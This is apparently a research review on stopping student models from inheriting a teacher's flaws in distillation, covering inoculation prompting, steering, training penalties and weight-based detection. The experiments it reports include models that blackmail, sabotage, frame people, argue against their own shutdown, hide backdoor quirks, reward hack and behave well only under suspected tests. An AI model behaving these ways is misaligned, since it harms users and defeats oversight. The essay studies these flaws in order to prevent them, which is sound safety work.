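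The last column gives the correlation between how strongly an instruction brings out the habit in the untrained model and how well it prevents the student from learning the habit. A developer can therefore try candidate instructions on the student before training and keep the ones that produce the habit most reliably. This failed for a Qwen base model with no training in following instructions, because none of the candidates made it cheat. The effects of wording are also hard to predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the student's tendency to agree with wrong answers much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

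The best-known use of inoculation prompting is in reinforcement learning, where models sometimes learn reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has trained its production models with prompts that present reward hacking as allowed, and found that this substantially reduced the emergent misalignment that learning to reward hack can cause.

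### How exactly the prompt must name the trait

Prasanna and colleagues tried a series of training prompts, ranging from meaningless text to an exact statement of the teacher's trait, which said that the student loved a particular animal. The prompts in between said that the student loved animals in general, said that it loved a fictional member of the species (such as Hedwig, the owl in the Harry Potter books), or repeated the animal's name three times. The more exactly a prompt named the preference, the less of it passed to the student, and vague prompts did not suppress it. None of the prompts made much difference to the student's gain in mathematics.

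Tan and colleagues had found a similar result with number sequences. Their GPT-4.1 student named the owl in 25% of its answers after training on an owl-loving teacher's numbers, up from about 10%. Telling the student during training that it loved owls, or that it hated them, prevented the rise, but telling it that it loved birds did not. The student may have learned an association with owls rather than a preference for them, which would fit the finding that students of cat-hating teachers often named cats as favourites.

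These results bear on the family trials' suggestion that naming a harmful pattern helps to stop it. Tan and colleagues ran a test close to the one proposed there, using the emergent misalignment that comes from training on insecure code. A prompt saying that the model's code often contained a subtle error greatly reduced the misalignment. A similar prompt saying only that the model wrote code for users did not, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the reduction.

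Inoculation prompting only partly resembles the family programme. A parent in ABC names an automatic reaction to override it, while an inoculation prompt tells the student to have the flaw. The prompt also has to be accurate in a different way. "You hate owls" works even though the teacher loves owls, but the model that wrote insecure code kept writing it after training with a prompt about being malicious, because that prompt described the general misalignment and not the coding habit.

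Developers will often know less about a flaw than these researchers did, though a prompt can be somewhat vague and still work. When Tan and colleagues hid misalignment behind a secret trigger, a prompt describing a model that turned malicious at "an unusual token" worked nearly as well as one that gave the token. But Prasanna and colleagues point to evidence that more realistic flaws need long and detailed prompts. A developer who suspects only that the teacher is somehow misaligned may not know enough to write one.

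### When a prompt brings the trait back

A student that learns a flaw only under a certain instruction may show the flaw when given that instruction again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which 90 answers matched details of Hitler's life, such as a favourite composer. The trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the dataset's unusual formatting. The researchers inoculated other copies by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, most of these copies almost never called themselves Hitler. When the researchers restored the instruction, nearly 100% of answers gave the name Hitler, which is worse than without inoculation. Some copies also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

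Harmless prompts can also draw misaligned answers from inoculated models. GPT-4.1 models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while learning to write insecure code gave misaligned answers under prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". A model without this training didn't give such answers under the same prompts.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for what such prompts have in common. They trained small Qwen models on harmful advice in five fields, including medicine and finance, with the same malicious-assistant instruction. On average, 1.2% of answers were misaligned with no system prompt and 48.1% with the instruction restored. Because the instruction is explicitly to be malicious, part of the 48.1% may come from the models following it.

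Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer a range of other prompts and compared them with its activations on the inoculated training examples. The closer the two were, the more misalignment the prompt tended to bring back, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 in two sizes of model. Similarity in the prompts' wording gave only 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, with capital letters as the trait, activation similarity was an even better predictor and wording similarity was useless. These are correlations in one family of models, but they suggest a check that takes little compute, in which a developer ranks the system prompts customers are likely to use by activation similarity and tests the closest ones first.

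Using an instruction no user would type doesn't solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learned that an invented token marked a quarantined environment. After the models were trained further on risky advice, every system prompt containing the token made them more misaligned, and prompts that negated the token or replaced it with an English synonym often did too.

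Training a model on its own answers can make the trait less likely to return. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to give false answers. When the instruction was restored, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if a Qwen model had written them. A DeepSeek model also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen didn't. Including the reasoning behind the answers helped too. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably had both advantages, because the model trains on its own attempts and their reasoning. Ordinary distillation uses another model's text and may leave out the reasoning, so a developer should expect a higher risk that the trait will return.

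Still, inoculation seems to do more than make a trait appear only when the prompt is present. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in models built on three different bases, and some of the protection remained when the test included the prompt. Further training may also help. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would have without it. The developer would then need to test paraphrases of the prompt, since a student could learn to ignore one wording and still react to others.

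### Steering towards the trait

A developer who can read and change a model's activations can supply the trait without a prompt. Runjin Chen and colleagues described how in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a trait direction in the activations, and the developer starts from a short description of the trait, such as sycophancy. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its absence, together with questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. At a chosen layer, the persona vector is

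$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}},$$

the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over those that don't.

The vector can help screen data. For each training prompt, the developer measures how much further the teacher's answer lies along $v$ than the answer the student would have given by itself. If the average difference is high, training is likely to strengthen the trait, and the highest-scoring examples are the ones to inspect. Chen and colleagues tested this mainly on data that showed malice, sycophancy, invented facts or plain mistakes. It may not work on data with no visible sign of the trait, since a similar comparison failed on Hadley and Gultepe's number sequences.

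In preventative steering, the developer adds a multiple of $v$ to the student's activations during training, pushing it towards the trait, and stops when training ends. The steering supplies some of the push needed to match the teacher's answers, so the weights change less in that direction. Suppose that pushes simply add up, and that matching the teacher's answers takes a total push of 5 units along $v$. In ordinary training, the weights have to change enough to supply all 5. If steering supplies 4, the weights need to supply only 1, and only that 1 remains once the steering stops. Pushes don't add up this neatly in real networks, and too strong a push can damage the student's other learning.

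Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen and Llama models for three traits: malice, sycophancy and making up facts. It limited the growth of each trait and harmed the models' general knowledge less than training normally and then steering the finished model away from the trait.

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting both supply the trait from outside, so training doesn't have to build it into the weights. They may work in much the same way inside the model, since Blank and colleagues found that a prompt about loving an animal acts largely like adding a fixed vector to the activations. Wichers and colleagues prefer prompts because they are simpler to use. With steering, users can't type the vector into a chat window, but a prompt that moves the activations in a similar direction might still bring the trait back, as the results of Kwon and colleagues suggest for inoculation.

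### Keeping the student within a corridor

Another approach is to train the student normally until it starts to move along the trait direction, then push it back. Liu and colleagues derived this method from an account of how a hidden preference builds up during SFT.

The account starts with the data. For a request $p$ and the teacher's answer $r$, the preference gap is

$$G(p,r)=\log P(r\mid s_b,p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r\mid s_k,p),$$

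where $s_b$ is the prompt that gave the teacher its trait and $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are neutral prompts. Cho and colleagues' screen for suspected biases uses nearly the same quantity. If the teacher wrote $r$ under $s_b$, the average gap over its possible answers is

$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_b\,\Vert\,P_k\bigr)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $P_b$ and $P_k$ are the teacher's distributions over answers under the two prompts. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. So if the prompt changes the teacher's answers at all, those answers lean towards the trait on average, although any single answer may lean the other way.

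Each training step then moves the student along the trait direction by an amount that depends partly on the gap and partly on everything else in the example. The total drift after $T$ steps is $S_T+N_T$, where $S_T$ is the sum of the gaps' effects and $N_T$ is the sum of the rest. The student drifts towards the trait whenever $S_T$ is larger than the size of $N_T$. A signal too weak to see in one example can therefore exceed the noise over many steps. Suppose each step adds 0.01 from the gap and a random amount of about 0.1, up or down, from everything else. After 100 steps, the signal and the typical noise are both about 1. After 10,000 steps, the signal is 100 and the noise is only about 10, because the random amounts partly cancel.

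The experiments are consistent with this explanation, as were those of Kitkana and Arora. Across single examples, the gap correlated with how far the student moved in one training step at only 0.05 to 0.27. When the researchers sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85.

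To control the drift, Liu and colleagues estimate the student's position along the trait direction from the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of test answers. If $\delta$ is the change in position since training began, they add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\lambda\left[\max(0,\ \delta-\tau_{\text{high}})^2+\max(0,\ \tau_{\text{low}}-\delta)^2\right].$$

While $\delta$ lies between $\tau_{\text{low}}$ and $\tau_{\text{high}}$, the penalty is zero and the student trains normally. Outside this range, the penalty grows with the square of $\delta$'s distance from the nearer bound. The table gives some of the results for students that shared a base model with their teacher and trained on its number sequences.

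| Student | Trait | Before training | Ordinary SFT | With the corridor | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Owls | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% | −0.08 |
| Qwen | Dogs | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% | −0.10 |
| Qwen | Whales | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% | −0.12 |
| Qwen | Malicious answers | 0% | 29.5% | 6.4% | 0.00 |
| Llama | Owls | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% | −4.34 |

The corridor reduced a harmful trait as well as animal preferences. It removed nearly four fifths of the malicious answers, but a model that gives malicious answers 6% of the time is still unfit for use. The rates under ordinary SFT varied widely between runs, so the size of each improvement is uncertain. The accuracy figures are weak evidence that the corridor preserves skill, because they measure how well the student continues lists of numbers, a task with no practical use. Even on that task, the Llama students in the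 animal experiments lost about four points. Developers would need to test the corridor on something like the olympiad problems to find out how much skill the student loses.

The corridor blocks the student from moving in one direction and leaves it free to move in the others. It compares well with a common, blunter restraint that penalises any departure from the original model's probabilities. That penalty lowered accuracy by about 12 points when it reduced malicious answers as much as the corridor did. General restraints can even backfire, as low LoRA ranks and weight penalties did for Feng and colleagues.

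This freedom might also let a trait grow along a direction the developer isn't watching. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which researchers blocked the internal features behind emergent misalignment. The misalignment stayed low in short training runs but later returned, apparently by another route. In one of their own experiments, a Gemma student's preference for tigers rose slightly even as its measured position moved away from the trait. The developer also has to know the trait well enough to write the biased prompt and the test answers.

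Experiments with number sequences may understate how much training has to block when the student and teacher have different base models. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a Llama student trained on number sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred owls named the owl only about 1% of the time. The Llama student in the mathematics experiment also had a Qwen teacher, but it named the teacher's animal in 34% of its answers. It had trained on ordinary conversation, which gives a teacher far more opportunity to express a preference than a list of numbers does.

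### Choosing a method

| Method | What the developer must know or have | Cost | Traits tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating fewer answers (Prasanna and colleagues) | Nothing about the trait | No extra training; may suit some skills badly | Animal preferences |
| Paraphrasing prompts (Prasanna and colleagues) | A trusted model to write the paraphrases | One pass over the prompts | Animal preferences |
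| Paraphrasing answers (Prasanna and colleagues) | A trusted model to write the paraphrases | One pass over the answers; 4 to 24 points of accuracy | Animal preferences |
| Mixing in the student's answers (Prasanna and colleagues) | Nothing about the trait | Lost skill, with no net gain | Animal preferences |
| Inoculation prompting (Tan and colleagues; Wichers and colleagues) | The trait, named closely | Almost none in training; extra tests for prompts that bring the trait back | Animal preferences, sycophancy, insults, reward hacking, emergent misalignment |
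| Preventative steering (Chen and colleagues) | A description of the trait; access to activations | Computing the vector and tuning its strength | Malice, sycophancy, invented facts |
| Corridor (Liu and colleagues) | A prompt that produces the trait; access to weights | Extra scoring during training; about 4 points of accuracy in Llama's animal runs | Animal preferences, malicious answers |

If the developer doesn't know what the teacher's flaw is, repetition is worth trying first, then paraphrased prompts, since both leave the teacher's answers intact and are probably inexpensive. Some methods can also remove an unknown trait from the finished student. If the developer does know the flaw, it can add an inoculation prompt and test several wordings on the student beforehand. Steering or a corridor makes sense when the student will run under many different system prompts, because any of them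 might undo an inoculation, but neither method has yet been shown to work under those conditions.

Prasanna and colleagues suggest that combining methods could work even better, but they didn't test this. They had hoped to use misaligned teachers instead of animal-loving ones, but the misaligned teachers they trained had lost too much mathematical ability to be worth copying. The best comparison of these methods therefore concerns a harmless trait.

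## Training the student on reasons for rejecting the flaw

Clean examples can cover only the situations a developer thinks of. A student that had learned why blackmail is wrong might also refuse to falsify records, even if its training never mentioned records. In Anthropic's experiments, training a model on answers that explained good behaviour improved it far more than training it on answers that only showed good behaviour. But no published experiment appears to have tried this on a flaw inherited from a teacher. In the closest experiment, a small amount of contrary data overrode principles the model had already learned.

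### Three ways to teach reasons

The most direct way to teach the student reasons for rejecting the flaw is to train it on explanations of principles. These can be documents about how a model should behave, or answers that include the reasons behind them.

Another way is self-criticism, which *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced. A model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against a written principle and revises it. The developer then trains a model on the revised answers without the criticism, so the student's training data contains better answers but not necessarily the reasons for them. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, a model compares answers against the principles, and its choices help to set the reward.

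Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the usual steps. A model that reasons well receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer removes the policy from the prompts, filters out poor examples, and trains the student on the rest. Reinforcement learning often follows. Because the student never sees the policy in its prompts, it has to learn from the reasoning which rules apply.

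In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It says it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

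### Good answers with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people in Anthropic's tests. They attribute most of the problem to gaps in Claude's safety training, which was almost entirely ordinary chat and included no examples of Claude using tools as an agent. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of answers and measured how often each copy misbehaved in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

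| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same method with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

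For the first set of answers, the researchers kept only those in which Claude did not misbehave. For the second set, they wanted more reasoning, so they gave Claude an instruction while it wrote the answers and removed it before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Claude behaved well in both sets, but in the second it also discussed its ethical obligations. Some comparisons gave similar results when every set had 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

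In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more widely without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible. These conversations are much less like the tests than the other training data, in which Claude itself has to act. Even so, the model trained on them also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Training on scenarios like the tests can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

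The final rewrite of the advice was a form of self-criticism. A fresh copy of Claude read each answer alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without this step, the advice barely helped, but the rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons given for it.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, used a control to separate the effect of reasons from that of other added text. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers that ended with the result in a box, then tested whether it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. After training on those answers alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. When each training answer began with a statement that the model always boxes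 its final answer, the rate was 94.5%. Replacing that statement with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" still gave a rate of 62.5%, though other irrelevant sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%.

The stated rule worked best, but irrelevant text produced much of the effect, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Anthropic's comparison didn't test irrelevant text, so some of its improvement may have had little to do with ethics.

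Reasons can strengthen a flaw too. De la Fuente and Conmy trained models on answers in which an AI argued against its own shutdown. Models trained on the answers with the most explicit reasons showed the strongest self-preservation in new scenarios. In one, the model ran a university help desk during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available, citing the experience it had built up. A developer should therefore be especially wary of a flawed teacher's answers when they justify the flaw.

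Which model writes the reasons also matters. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the training answers to make their reasons more explicit, the Qwen student picked up the intended trait more strongly but lost accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When the student rewrote the answers itself, it kept more of its accuracy but picked up less of the trait.

### Teaching principles before SFT

A developer can also teach principles before SFT, using documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write articles, podcast transcripts and other documents about its constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. The stories described the characters' decisions and reasons, and many were about everyday situations, such as a difficult conversation. Training on this material reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to target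 blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on requests designed to test whether the model would cause harm.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI got a much less encouraging result. Its researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose to behave well, a second copy on documents in which AIs misbehaved, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

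The first copy did best and the second worst on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On more realistic tests, the advantage mostly disappeared. The first two copies behaved about equally well in most chat tests, and all three behaved about equally well on average when acting as agents. One exception was blackmail, where the documents about good behaviour helped.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different documents and different training afterward. OpenAI used fictional scenarios with a good and a bad choice, while Anthropic's documents also discussed the principles at length. OpenAI's result is still a good reason to repeat the tests after all later training, because a benefit that appears right after training on the documents may not last.

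In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model learns a principle and then sees data that contradict it. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to crews. Its charter requires it to give each run to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, whatever the crew charges. The researchers trained a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

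When the two choices differed, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the SFT with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones in which the AI violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

A flawed teacher's answers could have the same effect on a student that had already learned why the flaw is wrong. In the Gemini experiments, changing less than 1% of the answers increased blackmail. However, Baines and colleagues' test made it unusually hard for the charter to keep its influence, because only the 164 contrary examples showed which motive mattered. In another run, equal numbers of examples favoured the charter and the cheapest crew, and the charter still lost influence. The test also used a fictional world. A model that has read about blackmail throughout pretraining may be less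 affected by a few bad examples, but the experiment can't test that.

Describing a rule also worked less well than showing it. The charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the SFT examples demonstrated only five. Training on documents about the whole charter raised GLM's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two clauses but gave no examples of an AI following them.

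Training on documents may still help good behaviour last. De la Fuente and Conmy tested two versions of a larger Qwen model that other researchers had trained on a philosophy of impermanence, partly to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. One version had trained only on example answers with reasoning, while the other had trained on documents before the example answers. After further training on harmless, unrelated examples, the first lost up to 88% of its improvement and the second up to 39%. These figures come from one run of each.

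### Reasoning about a policy does not erase old habits

Pathmanathan and Huang tested deliberative alignment on combinations of seven teachers and six students. A larger or safer teacher didn't always produce a safer student. Even after learning to reason about safety, the students sometimes gave unsafe answers, and those answers often contained safety reasoning.

The unsafe answers seemed to come from the student's original model. The student's activations were more similar to the original model's after an unsafe answer than after a safe one. For many prompts that produced an unsafe answer on the first attempt, more than half of the eight answers the researchers sampled were safe.

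The researchers picked the one of the eight answers whose activations were least similar to the original model's. On three sets of attacks, this reduced the success rate by an average of 28 to 35%, but performance fell by about 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a general knowledge test. The flaw here came from the student's earlier training, not from its teacher. Policy reasoning therefore may not remove a trait the student already has, including one it inherited in an earlier round of distillation.

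### Reciting reasons without acting on them

A student may learn to explain why a flaw is wrong without becoming less likely to show it, as happened in the experiment by Baines and colleagues. The model that had seen the 164 contrary examples rarely followed the charter, but it described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that had not seen them. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of SFT, a Gemma model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and still chose the cheapest crew.

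Training a model to act on its own stated rules may not solve this. *Self-CTRL* (2026) raises the possibility that a model trained this way follows its rules on the training prompts but not on new ones. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Other evidence suggests that explanations and behaviour can change together. Among Kutasov and colleagues' models, those that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail least. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed its principles, though more training on the documents could have improved memory and behaviour separately. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model learned to explain some of its behaviour while learning an unrelated new behaviour from examples alone, and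 could then explain the new behaviour accurately. This shows that a model's explanations can stay accurate as its behaviour changes, but not that the explanations influence the behaviour.

A model might also behave well only because it suspects a test. OpenAI's researchers point out that documents about AI safety could make a model better at recognising tests without making it safer. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have remembered it, but they could still have suspected it was artificial. Anthropic later found that frontier models still misbehaved in new simulated workplaces, for example by altering records or hiding a code change. This could mean the models had recognised the older tests, or that their training hadn't prepared them for the new situations. Tests drawn from real use are harder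 to recognise, and OpenAI built one for deception from anonymised ChatGPT conversations.

Psychologists face a similar problem with parents, because a coherent account of a painful childhood doesn't prove that a parent has changed. Checking such accounts took years of direct observation. A developer can observe a student in thousands of situations within hours, and can also vary how much the student must give up to behave well. Baines and colleagues did this by raising the price of the crew that the charter favoured. Their two models had sounded alike in conversation, but as the price rose, the model without contrary examples kept choosing that crew, while the model with them chose it less and less.

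### An experiment with four groups

Research on preventing inherited traits has mostly focused on methods other than teaching the student reasons to reject them. Egan and colleagues describe earlier methods for limiting subliminal learning, including inoculation prompting, but none that teaches reasons. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) concentrates on penalising a student for departing from its original probabilities.

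Conmy's blackmail experiment would be a good starting point for a test, because its models are open and its student rarely blackmailed before distillation. Four groups of students would start from the same weights and train on the same flawed answers from the same teacher. Each group would also get an equal amount of additional text:

| Group | Additional text |
|---|---|
| Neither | Neutral text |
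| Good examples only | Answers that refuse to blackmail or coerce people, without explanations, plus neutral text |
| Reasons only | Explanations of why coercion is wrong, with no examples of a model refusing it, plus neutral text |
| Both | The same good answers and the same explanations |

The neutral text matters because an irrelevant sentence had a large effect in the boxing experiment. Either the student or a model without the flaw could write the explanations. Having the student write them would help preserve its abilities.

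The most useful comparison is between students trained on good examples only and students trained on both good examples and reasons, tested in unfamiliar situations such as a chance to falsify records or hide a mistake. Suppose that, in those situations, students misbehave 25% of the time with neither kind of training, 15% with good examples only, 20% with reasons only and 5% with both. In this invented case, reasons work best when added to good examples, reducing misbehaviour by 10 percentage points compared with 5 on their own.

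*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) provides a precedent for testing on unfamiliar tasks. Its researchers collected matched records from a teacher with a safety policy and one without, using only tasks that both could complete. They trained students on 24 kinds of task without showing them the policy, and kept six other kinds for testing.

One run per group wouldn't be enough. Conmy's three runs of ordinary distillation gave blackmail rates up to 10 percentage points apart, which suggests a standard deviation of about 6 points. With that much variation, each group would need six or seven runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The developer should also measure each student's ordinary abilities, ask it to explain why coercion is wrong, and repeat the tests after further training on harmless data. The students given reasons have only learned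 to recite the principle if they explain it well but misbehave as often as the others.

If the experiment used self-criticism with reinforcement learning, the developer would also need to check the judge for the flaw. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's traits can reach a student through the judge's scores alone.

A further version could test whether reasons help against a trait that the training data don't show. The weakened refusals that Konig and colleagues studied would suit this test better than an animal preference. A developer could easily explain why a model should refuse harmful requests, but there is no good reason to reject a love of owls.

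## Testing the finished student for inherited traits and removing them

A student may still have its teacher's traits even after the developer has screened the data and adjusted the training. To test for them, the developer first compares the student's behaviour with that of two other models. Behavioural tests find only what somebody thought to look for, so researchers have also developed ways to search a student's weights and activations.

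### The student, its starting point and a control

The developer should compare the student with the model it started from, and with a control student trained the same way on data from a teacher without the flaw. The first comparison shows how much training changed the student. Almost any fine-tuning alters how a model answers, so the control is needed to show how much of that change would have happened without the flawed teacher.

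In a made-up example, a model gives in to a user's false objection 5% of the time before training. Afterwards, the student gives in 12% of the time and the control student 9%. Training in general accounts for four of the student's seven extra percentage points, and the flawed teacher for the other three. If each model gave only 200 answers, those three points could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference would also be about three points. Halving that error would take about 800 answers from each model. Training runs also vary by chance, so one student and one control may not be enough.

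Without a control, a developer who tests the student of a suspect teacher could wrongly conclude that it inherited a hidden goal. Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on the answers of an ordinary Llama model that had no hidden goal, then pressed the student to reveal one. It replied that its goal was "to prioritize self-replication and data accumulation". Llama without any extra training also claimed to have hidden goals, usually keeping users engaged.

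The tests also need to vary the form of the questions. Egan and colleagues trained students on written-out reasoning from teachers that loved a particular animal. The students seldom named that animal when asked for their favourite in one word, but named it more often when asked to give reasoning and an answer in the same tags as the training data. Conversation length matters too, because Gemma 3 shows signs of distress only after several turns. A developer should therefore test the student in both the format of its training data and the format its users will see, and give the control student every version of the test too.

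### Finding an unnamed trait in the weights

Egan and colleagues' method, called STIFLE, needs no guess about what the trait is. It assumes that a teacher that loves owls pushes every student in much the same direction, whatever the task, while the abilities a student needs vary from task to task. The developer has the teacher produce $m$ datasets on different tasks and trains a fresh copy of the same base model on each. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in weights from dataset $j$, the average change and the scatter matrix are

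$$\bar\Delta=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta_j,\qquad S=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^{\top}.$$

The scatter matrix records how much the students disagree along each direction. The estimated trait direction is

$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

When the directions vary independently, applying $S^{-1}$ divides the average along each direction by the variance along that direction. The table gives an invented example with nine datasets.

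| What the direction carries | Average | Variance | Weight (average ÷ variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trait present in every dataset | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| An ability some tasks use more than others | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| A trait present in only one dataset | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |

The plain average would point mostly towards the ability, because it is five times as large as either trait. After the division, the consistent trait has 80 times the ability's weight. Egan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They measure inconsistency as variance divided by the square of the average, which is 0.01 for the consistent trait and 0.16 for the ability. Apart from small error terms, the share of $\hat u$ that points away from the trait is at most the square of the trait's inconsistency divided by the ability's, which is about 0.4% here.

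In their experiments the weight changes had about 20 million dimensions, and the changes from nine datasets can't span that many, so $S$ has no ordinary inverse. The researchers add a small constant to its diagonal, which lets them rearrange the calculation to invert only a nine-by-nine matrix. Nearly all the computation goes into training the nine students.

To use the direction, the developer edits a student's weights:

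$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta-\alpha\,\langle\Delta,\hat u\rangle\,\hat u.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the student is unchanged, and at $\alpha=1$ the edit removes everything it learned along $\hat u$. Larger values reverse the sign of that learned change. When $\alpha$ was between about 5 and 8, the edited models mentioned the teacher's animal even in answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?". Above that range, they wrote gibberish. A developer who didn't know the trait could identify it from these answers, write a test for it, and then find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the test no longer detects it.

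Oddly, this works even when the student's component along $\hat u$ is reversed. At $\alpha=6$ that component has the opposite sign and is five times its original size, yet the model named the animal as both its favourite and its least favourite instead of avoiding it. The direction seems to represent the animal more than any liking for it. Similarly, students of cat-hating teachers named cats as animals they loved. A reversed push along a direction for sycophancy might produce bluntness, which would be harder to recognise as a sign of the inherited trait. Pushing both ways would be sensible, but Egan and colleagues report only one.

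Researchers tested STIFLE on ten tasks. The teacher continued lists of numbers, colours, human names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals, wrote code, solved school mathematics problems, answered common-sense questions, and summarised news articles. Students picked up the teacher's preferences from all ten tasks, but unevenly. Summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time, but never one for giraffes. A teacher that preferred lions kept adding Lionel and Leo to its lists of names, and students picked up the preference even after a judge had removed the lists containing those names.

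For each task, the researchers calculated $\hat u$ from the other nine tasks' students and subtracted it from the student they had left out. Some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference without harming performance, but the researchers didn't measure performance for code, and for lists they checked only whether the student kept to the required format. Mathematics, common-sense questions and summaries give better evidence that abilities survived. All the evidence comes from one seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with LoRA to favour one of nine animals.

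The proof assumes that the trait is more consistent across datasets than any ability, that its strength does not rise and fall with an ability, and that the tasks differ enough for their own effects to cancel out. A conditional trait may break the first assumption. In the table, the trait that appears in one dataset has the same average as the consistent one, but its weight is only a tenth of the ability's, so STIFLE would miss it. Egan and colleagues did not test conditional traits. They argue that a trait passed on erratically is less of a threat because the student won't show it across many situations. That is reasonable for a love of owls, but less reassuring for a habit of sabotaging code, which could do serious harm in a single setting.

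### Students that admit what their teachers hide

A student may also reveal a trait more readily than its teacher does. Prasanna and colleagues took 14 AuditBench models. Each was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had been given a secret quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained not to admit it. They had each model answer everyday requests, then trained the original Llama on its answers, using the teacher's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They asked teachers and students 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", under three system prompts.

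| System prompt | Teachers that confessed | Students that confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only a fictional name and developer | 4% | 16% |
| Encourages honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asks directly and forbids denial | 22% | 65% |

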